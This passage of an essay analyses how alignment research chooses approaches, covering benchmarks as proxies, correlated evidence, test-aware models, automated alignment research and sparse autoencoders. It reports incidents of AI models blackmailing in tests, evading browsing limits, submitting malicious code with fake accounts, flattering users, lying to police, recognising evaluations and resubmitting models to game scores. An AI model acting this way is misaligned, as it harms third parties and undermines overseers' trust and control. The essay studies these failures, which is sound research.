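Other critics objected that theorists cannot agree on which parts of alignment are hard. If so, many of those who persist with a hard problem have chosen the wrong one, which can waste as many years as choosing problems because they are easy to study. Early theoretical work relied heavily on analogies with evolution and on assumptions such as unlimited computing power. One critic thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models.

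Critics also challenged the story of Alice. Theoretical objections about a method's worst case do not show that a cruder version would fail in practice, so Alice may have given up at the first obstacle. Without outcomes, neither she nor her funder can tell whether she quit too early, and groups of researchers who choose separately already tend to abandon options too early. Several people supported publishing failed attempts as one remedy, so that the next person at least knows what Alice tried.

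Wentworth's claim about recruitment has less support. Only about 20% of participants in four recent cohorts of the MATS training programme were undergraduates, and about half of those it accepted were working professionals. The selection argument does not depend on this claim, because it would apply to physicists too if they also needed results to stay funded.

### Whether today's models are a fair guide

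How long alignment researchers must wait to see whether an approach works depends on how much they can learn from present models. Leike (2026) argues in *Alignment is not solved* that they can learn a great deal. By early 2025, several models trained heavily with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) had cheated on tests, lied or been willing to blackmail people, and Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo. The memo "didn't age well", Leike writes, because fairly simple changes to training worked. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the rate of blackmail in Anthropic's tests fell to essentially zero.

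Leike's best overall measure is automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly over six months in 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved around the same time. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but says it agrees with other tests and users' impressions.

If models keep improving in small steps, researchers could adjust their safeguards at each step. Leike thinks they need only a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work, so they don't have to align a superintelligence directly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* also describes progress as more incremental than some had feared, with successive models that let researchers try again. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says alignment will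 need repeated rounds of experiments. It calls it encouraging that models do not yet show much scheming or collusion, because people can then use some models to monitor others.

An experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog provides some direct evidence that lessons from one model carry over to a larger one. AI research agents looked for ways to reduce ten known alignment failures, and the best methods significantly reduced the failure they targeted, including in models up to 4.7 times larger. This is useful evidence about the next model or two, but much weaker evidence about systems that can recognise and defeat the tests, because size is not the main way those systems differ from the models tested.

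Another post on the Anthropic blog shows that good results on existing tests do not mean researchers have found every problem. Anthropic had reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but the post describes four further failure modes in frontier models, in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person standing in for someone else.

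Leike acknowledges that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. Once they no longer can, improving a model will feel like raising the score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Leike also reports that a good part of a year's work on hard fuzzy tasks brought little progress, for reasons the team does not really understand. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, similarly rates most current language models as pretty well aligned but, as its title says, does not consider the larger problem solved.

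Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think this limit is decisive. In their view, a method has to work on the first system able to overpower humanity, because nobody could try again if it failed. Researchers can repeat their experiments beforehand as often as they like, but only on systems whose failures people could survive, so they can't test a method under the conditions in which it has to work.

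A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose 20 generations of models lead to one that could do irreversible harm, and each generation has a 2% chance of a serious failure that earlier models gave no warning of. The chance of at least one such failure is 33%. If people catch and repair nine in ten of these failures in time, the chance of an unrepaired one falls to about 4%, which is roughly why iteration looks promising to Leike. Now suppose that nobody can repair a failure in the last generation, and that its chance of failing is 50% because it differs so much from earlier models. The total risk is then about 52%, nearly all of it from the last generation.

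The disagreement is therefore largely about how different the last step will be. Small steps make it easier to argue that each model resembles the one before, and Leike expects the transition to automated alignment researchers to be fairly continuous. But even a small increase in capability could let a system disable its overseers, and 19 good results provide little evidence about that. The two sides can also interpret the same good result differently, because a well-behaved model is evidence that the methods work if today's models are a fair guide to later ones, and mostly irrelevant otherwise.

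### What recent outcomes can tell apart

Evidence does sometimes come from real use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed with them too readily). OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. The update had looked good in the usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

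OpenAI's withdrawal of the update was about as fast and public as outcome feedback gets. It was evidence against giving users' approval too much weight in training, and against relying on general tests to catch a specific flaw. But it could not help anyone choose between debate and sparse autoencoders, because OpenAI would have been just as likely to withdraw the update whichever is better for aligning powerful systems. For that comparison, r = ½ in the waiting-time formula, and no number of such outcomes would correct a wrong cascade.

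Researchers could learn more from such a case by returning to the faulty model. Marks suggests testing whether an auditing agent can discover the sycophancy in the withdrawn GPT-4o, since people already know it is there. Researchers could then compare different tools on the same naturally occurring flaw, which did not happen in the original incident.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes failures in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In other cases it got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude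 Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. The cases show that models with extensive alignment training still sometimes exceed their limits when a task gives them a reason to. However, Anthropic did not write the report to compare alignment approaches, and it withheld some details to protect the organisations affected. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the report whether a different training method would have prevented the behaviour.

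A more serious incident that summer came closer to a comparison because it involved several models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

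Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training, or from models being more aware that they are in an evaluation. If both explanations predict the same good behaviour, neither this result nor more runs of the same evaluation can show which is right. Researchers would need to change how easily the model can recognise a test and see whether its behaviour changes too. Leike reports that the team working on Claude Opus 4.5 took a step in this direction by removing training data that had made the model more aware of evaluations, and that the resulting model was both less aware and less misaligned.

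These incidents are more informative about containment, the work of stopping a model from doing harm even if it tries. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run and alerts a person. The company also searched recent transcripts and found no case of a model breaking out of its own test environment, though models had used several configuration errors. A containment team can count escapes and blocked attempts within weeks. Marks treats containment as separate from alignment and notes that its progress is much easier to measure.

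Real incidents can therefore add to the pull towards tractable problems that Wentworth described. They provide quick results to people who work on containment or on specific failures of current models, and almost none to people who study how a much stronger system might deceive its overseers. Work on containment and current failures may well deserve more people, since the failures are real. But its successes would look the same whether or not powerful systems will need the work on deception instead.

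The response to the incidents may also leave researchers with fewer outcomes to observe. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and IANS reports that Anthropic has restricted some types of internet access during testing. Both precautions are sensible after models acted against real people and websites, but they also remove some of the conditions in which this behaviour was discovered.

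## Benchmark gains and demonstrations as substitutes for outcomes

Alignment researchers have few outcomes to observe, so they mostly judge approaches by proxies such as benchmark scores and demonstrations. Proxy results can arrive within hours, which removes the delay that prolongs a wrong cascade. But even a large number of these results can show only which approach does better on the proxy.

### How a proxy starts, prolongs or ends a cascade

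The basic cascade model can include this limit. Suppose researchers have run a benchmark so often that nobody doubts which of two approaches scores higher. Suppose also that everyone knows the probability, v, that the higher scorer is the better approach. All the benchmark results then count as one public signal of reliability v, and further runs add nothing. In the table, private signals are right 70% of the time, as before. The last two columns assume that the cascade formed before the benchmark existed, and the final column counts ground-truth outcomes, which are also right 70% of the time.

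| v | Nobody has chosen yet | Cascade on the lower scorer | Expected outcomes to break a wrong cascade on the higher scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benchmark | First researcher follows their own signal | – | 2.5 |
| 60% | First researcher follows their own signal | Continues | 5 |
| 80% | Cascade on the higher scorer starts at once | Breaks | 7.5 |
| 95% | Cascade on the higher scorer starts at once | Switches to the higher scorer | 12.5 |

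A proxy can end a wrong cascade only if it is at least as reliable a guide to the ground truth as one private signal. If the proxy matches the ground truth only 60% of the time and a private signal is more accurate, even ten thousand benchmark runs would not change anyone's choice.

A benchmark that is right 80% of the time starts a cascade by itself. Even a researcher with a contrary signal follows the score, so no private signal ever becomes visible and the field is wrong 20% of the time. Without the benchmark, the risk was 16%, or 25% if researchers break ties by tossing a coin. Whether the benchmark helps therefore depends on how researchers break ties, even though it is more reliable than any single researcher.

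When the worse approach scores higher, good scores also prolong the cascade. At 80%, researchers need three times as many contrary outcomes to break it, and the more they trust the benchmark, the harder its rare mistakes are to correct.

All this assumes that everyone knows v. Researchers who treat every benchmark win as new evidence about the ground truth will keep growing more confident without limit and dismiss the occasional contrary outcome as a fluke.

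### Suppressed heartbeats and deaths in CAST

Medicine has a clear case of a trusted proxy that failed. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats had an unusually high risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors inferred that the drugs would save lives. According to NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), they wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions, and many thought a placebo trial would be unethical. A few sceptics prevailed, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987.

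The doctors who ran CAST first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats went away. By March 1989 that was 1,727 of 2,309 patients, *Preliminary report* (1989) states. Everyone in the comparison was thus a success by the proxy. The investigators soon stopped the part of the trial that tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991) gives the final counts for those two drugs after an average of ten months:

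| Cause of death | On either drug (755 patients) | On placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, and most of the excess deaths were of the kind doctors had expected the drugs to prevent. The extra beats were a warning sign, but doctors were wrong to assume that a drug that removed them would also remove the danger.

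Four months before the first CAST results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test for substitute endpoints in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A substitute passes if doctors who know how it changed in a patient could not predict the real outcome any better by also learning which treatment the patient had. The substitute then captures everything the treatment does to that outcome. Extra heartbeats fail this test because patients on the drugs had fewer of them but died more often, so the drugs must have affected survival in some other way.

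*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, which gives reporting guidance for trials, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that checking them requires a trial that records the real outcome, and the substitute was supposed to make that trial unnecessary.

Applied to alignment, Prentice's question is whether the training method still matters when two models cheat equally rarely on a test. It does if one method made its model less inclined to cheat and the other made its model better at recognizing when it is being tested.

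Agreement on the proxy before CAST was also weaker than it looked. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021), following the philosopher Bennett Holman, describes a conference that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and drug companies held on whether suppressing extra beats was enough for approval. According to Holman, the cardiologist who led the expert panel had company support and blocked critical discussion. The FDA accepted the proxy, although several of its members acknowledged that it did not guarantee a benefit. Companies then published the same study several times in different journals. Even Bernard Lown, who had promoted the theory behind the drugs, warned that only a minority of patients needed such treatment.

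If Holman is right, money helped sustain this herding, so it was not a pure cascade. But a doctor who didn't know the history would have seen an expert consensus and many supportive papers.

### Many papers, few independent results

A study that appears three times still provides only one study's worth of evidence. Papers by different teams can also overlap as evidence, though to a lesser degree, because teams often share methods, test models and assumptions.

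Suppose n results estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average of the results has variance σ²(1+(n−1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent results would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent results that the n results are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

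| Correlation ρ | 10 results | 50 results | 500 results | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.3 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.96 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.96 | 2.0 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind and remarked that they "tend to be remarkably low". At ρ = 0.2, fifty papers provide as much information as fewer than five independent ones. In the waiting-time example with r = 0.6, a field needed 15 independent outcomes on average to break a wrong cascade. If its results share errors at ρ = 0.2, no number of them is equivalent to 15 independent outcomes. The comparison is rough because the formula applies to averages and a cascade depends on a running count, but it shows why a large literature can fail to correct a field.

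Crowding has a further drawback. One result from an unrelated method, with errors independent of the others, would raise the 4.6 by 1, while another 450 papers of the usual kind would raise it by about a third. Yet a cascade leads researchers to write the 450 papers, and it probably raises ρ as well, because those papers all use the popular approach's tools.

AI judges, which grade the answers in many benchmarks, can make correlated errors. Researchers sometimes combine several judges, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on classifying how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and a panel of any size with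 that correlation would be worth at most about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Papers by human teams may well be less correlated than this, so ρ = 0.2 is an illustration, not an estimate for alignment.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this problem could produce a badly wrong safety assessment even if every paper behind it is sound. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). All ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

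The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, if the theory is right, each of ten papers gets its reassuring result 80% of the time for a model that isn't scheming and 20% of the time for one that is. Someone who takes the theory for granted multiplies the odds against scheming by four for each paper, or by about a million for all ten. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that a scheming model would then produce the reassuring results just as often as one that isn't scheming. The ten papers together now multiply the odds by only about 10. Two papers would already multiply them by 6.4, and a thousand would still multiply them by only about 10.

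Researchers can allow for shared assumptions they know about, so Bowkis and colleagues worry more about unnoticed ones, and about correlations that change suddenly when a new model gains an ability that many papers had ruled out. They suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from engineering safety cases, which map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Mapping only a few key papers would be easier, but someone would have to choose the right ones.

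### What safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark can help people choose between alignment approaches only if it measures alignment rather than something else that improves at the same time. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. It combined a dozen capability tests into one score for each of several dozen models and compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks.

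Many of the correlations were high. The correlation with general capability was 0.79 for MT-Bench, on which an AI judge grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so these two alignment measures were hardly distinct from capability tests. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for the resulting risk that developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

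When a benchmark's scores correlate highly with model capability, a gain is poor evidence that a particular alignment approach worked, because the score would have risen anyway as models improved. The correlation doesn't prove that the benchmark is wrong, since a more capable model may really cause fewer accidents. Ren and colleagues also pointed out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

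In a later study, *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, often in alignment benchmarks that used terms such as "harmlessness". Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Because so few articles tested whether differences could be due to chance, some reported gains are probably noise, like many of the gains from Transformer modifications. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and also called for better probabilistic measures.

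Safety benchmarks with the same label also tend to rank models differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, but for safety benchmarks the correlations were often weak. BBQ-accuracy, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new models.

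Weak agreement between benchmarks can mean that one of them is bad, or that each measures a different and legitimate part of a broad idea such as safety. Either way, researchers can't add up wins on several benchmarks as if they were independent evidence of one quality. The formula for correlated results assumes that every result estimates the same thing.

Differences between benchmarks matter most when someone treats one score as a summary. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether each record is unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on the main measure. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, although all five could tell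 safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was the least likely of 18 models to carry out harmful tasks. But it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the group. An alignment approach could therefore look excellent on one of these benchmarks and useless on the other.

Wang and colleagues also nearly reported a spurious pattern. Among the first seven models, those that did better on one of these two measures tended to do worse on the other (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. When researchers compare approaches on only a handful of models, a chance result can easily start a cascade.

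### Models that recognise a test

Choosing better questions doesn't help if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. A model that can recognise one test can probably recognise others built in the same way, so errors are correlated across tests. If there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model would recognise every test and pass them all, a perfect record across thousands of tests multiplies the odds that the model is aligned by at most 10.

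By 2026, developers were treating this as a practical problem. The changes to Claude Opus 4.5's training data and the disagreement over AISI's cybersecurity tests both arose from it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a model might find out that it is being tested if an AI agent writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py" where the model can read it. They think a human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake. Models can also infer who wrote a text from subtle clues that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check.

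Choosing training methods by their test scores could make the problem worse, because a method that teaches a model to recognise tests also raises its score. Researchers can guard against this by measuring test awareness separately and rejecting any method that increases it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this with the larger models in their experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. But a measure of awareness is also a proxy, and it could miss a model that recognises a test without showing any sign of it.

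### Automated research on ten known failures

The main part of that August 2026 experiment shows how much researchers can do when reasonable proxies exist. Chen and colleagues picked ten alignment failures that already had public benchmarks, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and reward hacking, in which a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method to reduce it.

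An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and got back a score. It posted the result to a forum that all five agents could read, and started again. This went on until the scores stopped improving or 48 hours had passed.

Chen and colleagues made the proxies hard to game:

- The score combined three to five benchmarks in such a way that a method had to improve all of them to score above zero.
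- Agents never saw the test questions and could not train the model on a stronger model's answers.
- A method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.
- One further benchmark for each failure stayed secret until the end.

The top method beat the original model on the secret benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison that used Petri, an automated tool for auditing models over multi-turn conversations. But when agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over to other tests. Several different proxies for the same failure were a much better guide than one.

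For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, and each could spend up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The setup favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't regard it as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

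The agents also converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used a single family of training methods. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. But on two other failures, the agents abandoned their first choice of training method once another scored better. Fast feedback should have this effect on a herd, although it could move the agents only towards whatever the benchmarks measured.

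Sharing results seemed to help in a test on sycophancy, where agents that could read each other's results closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 17% for agents that couldn't. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance, but it fits Rosenstock and colleagues' conclusion that sharing less is useful only when a problem is very hard to learn about.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This score is impressive for a method that used about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced it.

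Chen and colleagues note that their tests are proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that the results may not apply to research that is hard to check. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that agents have no benchmark to improve on for failures that nobody has discovered, and that other failures may appear only after days of agentic work, which would make each trial slow and expensive. They therefore expect that alignment could progress more slowly than capabilities even with automated researchers.

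### What a demonstration proves

A single demonstration can be much more persuasive than a benchmark score. It is enough to show that something can happen, but showing how often it happens requires counting across many cases, and showing that a remedy works generally requires testing it in situations its inventors did not choose.

Lynch and colleagues (2025) devised fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. A single transcript of a model doing either refutes the claim that it never would. But the transcript doesn't show how often the model would do so in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to look for misconduct.

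Wang and colleagues measured behavior in the same kind of scenario by recording 100 decisions for each model. Models that did better on knowledge tests tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44, whereas Ren and colleagues found that more capable models scored as safer on many older benchmarks. The sample of 21 models was small, though, and one strong correlation in the same study had already vanished when more models were added.

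Even a perfect record over 100 decisions doesn't rule out a low rate of misbehavior. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand decisions has about a 90% chance of making all 100 without misbehaving, but in a million similar situations it would misbehave about a thousand times. These rates apply only to situations like the test scenarios, which may be rare in real use.

The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found demonstrate a remedy. The researchers tested them more widely than most demonstrations are tested, on secret benchmarks, in open-ended audits and on larger models. The results are good evidence that the methods reduce those ten failures in models of roughly that kind. Showing that they also prevent failures nobody was looking for would require different tests. For example, Anthropic's original blackmail tests did not reveal the failures the company described later.

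A successful demonstration is usually weak evidence about which approach will align powerful systems, because an approach's inventors choose the model, the task and when to publish. Suppose an approach that will eventually work produces a good demonstration 95% of the time, and one that won't work does so 85% of the time. The demonstration then provides about as much evidence as an outcome with r = 0.53 in the waiting-time formula. A striking demonstration can still attract many people, as the levitating sample of LK-99 did.

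### Seeing mostly successes

Researchers also see a larger share of the successful attempts than of the failed ones. *Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias in the Transmission of Cultural Traits* (Hirshleifer and Plotkin, 2021) models firms that decide in turn whether to adopt a project. Each firm sees the results of earlier adopters, but failures are more likely than successes to stay hidden. Firms that don't allow for the missing failures become too optimistic, and the resulting boom may collapse or last forever.

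Suppose a research approach succeeds in 30% of attempts, and teams publish 90% of their successes and 20% of their failures. Out of 100 attempts, readers see 27 successes and 14 failures, so the approach appears to succeed about 66% of the time.

In Cao and Hirshleifer's example, a cascade on an approach with a 30% success rate is certain to end when outcomes are visible. If people count only the published results, the cascade has a 48% chance of never ending. Visible outcomes protect the field from a poor approach only if failures are as visible as successes.

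Readers could correct for this if they knew how many attempts had begun. With the same publication rates, 59% of attempts at this approach would produce no paper, compared with 31% for an approach that succeeds 70% of the time. Each project that starts but produces no paper would nearly double the odds that the approach is the poor one. But readers can count these projects only if teams announce them at the start.

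Chen and colleagues built a safeguard of this kind into their experiment. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing the result, and every result went on the forum, good or bad. The monitors still flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a higher score. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A human team that repeats an experiment until it works and reports only the last run distorts its results in the same way, and readers of its paper have no log to check.

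### The case for using proxies

These problems are reasons to use proxies carefully, but alignment researchers have little else to use. Proxies can be very good. NIH notes that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also reduce strokes, heart attacks or early deaths, and that trials with substitute endpoints are faster and cheaper and need fewer patients. Doctors can trust blood pressure more than extra heartbeats because trials have compared it with patients' outcomes. Alignment researchers can't yet make that comparison for powerful systems, but they can check one proxy against another that is harder to game. For example, Chen and colleagues found that models did better in the Petri audits as their benchmark scores rose.

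Proxies are most useful for eliminating weak ideas early. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed methods would really help, and a benchmark passes 95% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. It eliminates 36 of the 90 bad methods and loses, on average, half of one good method. Only about 15% of the methods that pass are good, so passing is not a reason to trust a method, but researchers avoid spending years on the 36 bad methods that fail. An alignment method that can't reduce a known failure in a small model today needs a very good explanation of why it would work on a stronger one.

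A shared test also gives newcomers evidence besides the opinions of the thought leaders Marks described. A junior researcher who reruns a benchmark may find that a celebrated method doesn't beat a simple baseline. It is then safer for the researcher to voice doubts, because they can show others the result instead of relying on reputation.

Quick, small tests could also help with rival approaches that nobody tries, because the first person to try one would need less time and computing power. If a trial takes 30 minutes on one chip, someone may run it out of curiosity. But the benchmark has to be fair to the rival approach. If people designed it around the popular one, the rival may score low only because it was built to do something else.

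## Tests with a known answer and the retreat from sparse autoencoders

Nobody can yet observe whether an approach aligns powerful systems, but researchers can test approaches on smaller problems whose answers they already know. They can try a tool on texts that people have labelled, hide a flaw in a model and ask others to find it, or use the correct answers for scoring but not for training. In early 2025, tests on labelled texts led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to step back from sparse autoencoders, which had been among the field's most popular topics for over a year.

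### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. A single number in the list rarely has one clear meaning. A common explanation is superposition, which means that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so the concepts have to share them. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to pull the concepts apart again. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the standard design:

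1. The autoencoder takes in the activations x for one token at one layer.
2. Its encoder computes a much longer list, z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc), where the function σ sets weak values to zero. Each entry of z is a feature.
3. Its decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features, as x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec.
4. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to keep ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀ small. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty λ for every feature that is not zero.

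The penalty makes the autoencoder describe each token with few features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used one with about 131,000 features, of which about 114 are active at a time.

Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn, so they must work out afterwards what each feature means. Usually another language model reads passages in which the feature is active and writes a label for it. Researchers can also steer the original model by fixing a feature at a high value and passing the altered activations to the next layer.

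Researchers first judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the activations, how few features they needed and how readable the features were. These are all proxies, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features.

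A readable label can also mislead. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature labelled as mentions of living rooms responded to the English words and not to the idea. A classifier using the feature to detect the phrase scored 0.99 on English text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.64 when they translated the text into French.

### The wave from 2023

The surge of work on sparse autoencoders began with two papers from autumn 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and another by Cunningham and colleagues. Both showed that sparse autoencoders could find many features that people could interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues list seven improved designs that appeared between late April and December 2024. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, for example,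 offered a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

Paper counts give only a rough idea of the wave's size. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched the Scopus database for "mechanistic interpretability", the name of the wider field, and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The search must have missed many papers, since Wiblin, introducing an interview with DeepMind's Neel Nanda, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reviewed 138 studies on sparse autoencoders, mainly from 2024 to 2026.

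### Simple baselines win

Researchers can use a downstream task to judge a sparse autoencoder without knowing the model's true concepts. If the autoencoder's features are meaningful, they should help with some practical job that people can score.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on two such tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. The tests covered 500 concepts for each of two layers in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The concepts came from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features, which should have helped the autoencoders if the labels were accurate. For detection, a language model wrote texts with and without each concept, as well as harder examples that used a related word in another sense. For steering, an AI judge scored each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the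 concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that scored 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

| Method | How it works | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ask a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Train a small add-on to the model | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | Subtract average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
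| Linear probe | Learn a weighted sum of activations from labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | Count the words in the text | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | Use the feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | Use the feature that best separates the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows show that poor labels explained most of the weak detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick features, detection rose to 0.917, though counting words did about as well. Steering did not improve. Prompting easily beat sparse autoencoders at steering, but this is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because developers train these models to follow instructions. However, the difference in means, which requires only averaging and subtraction, also steered better than sparse autoencoders.

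Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions that should favour sparse autoencoders. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page, and made them harder by limiting the examples, unbalancing the classes, mislabelling some of the training data or changing the type of text between training and testing. Under these conditions, a classifier built on a few meaningful features should have performed better than one that could use every activation.

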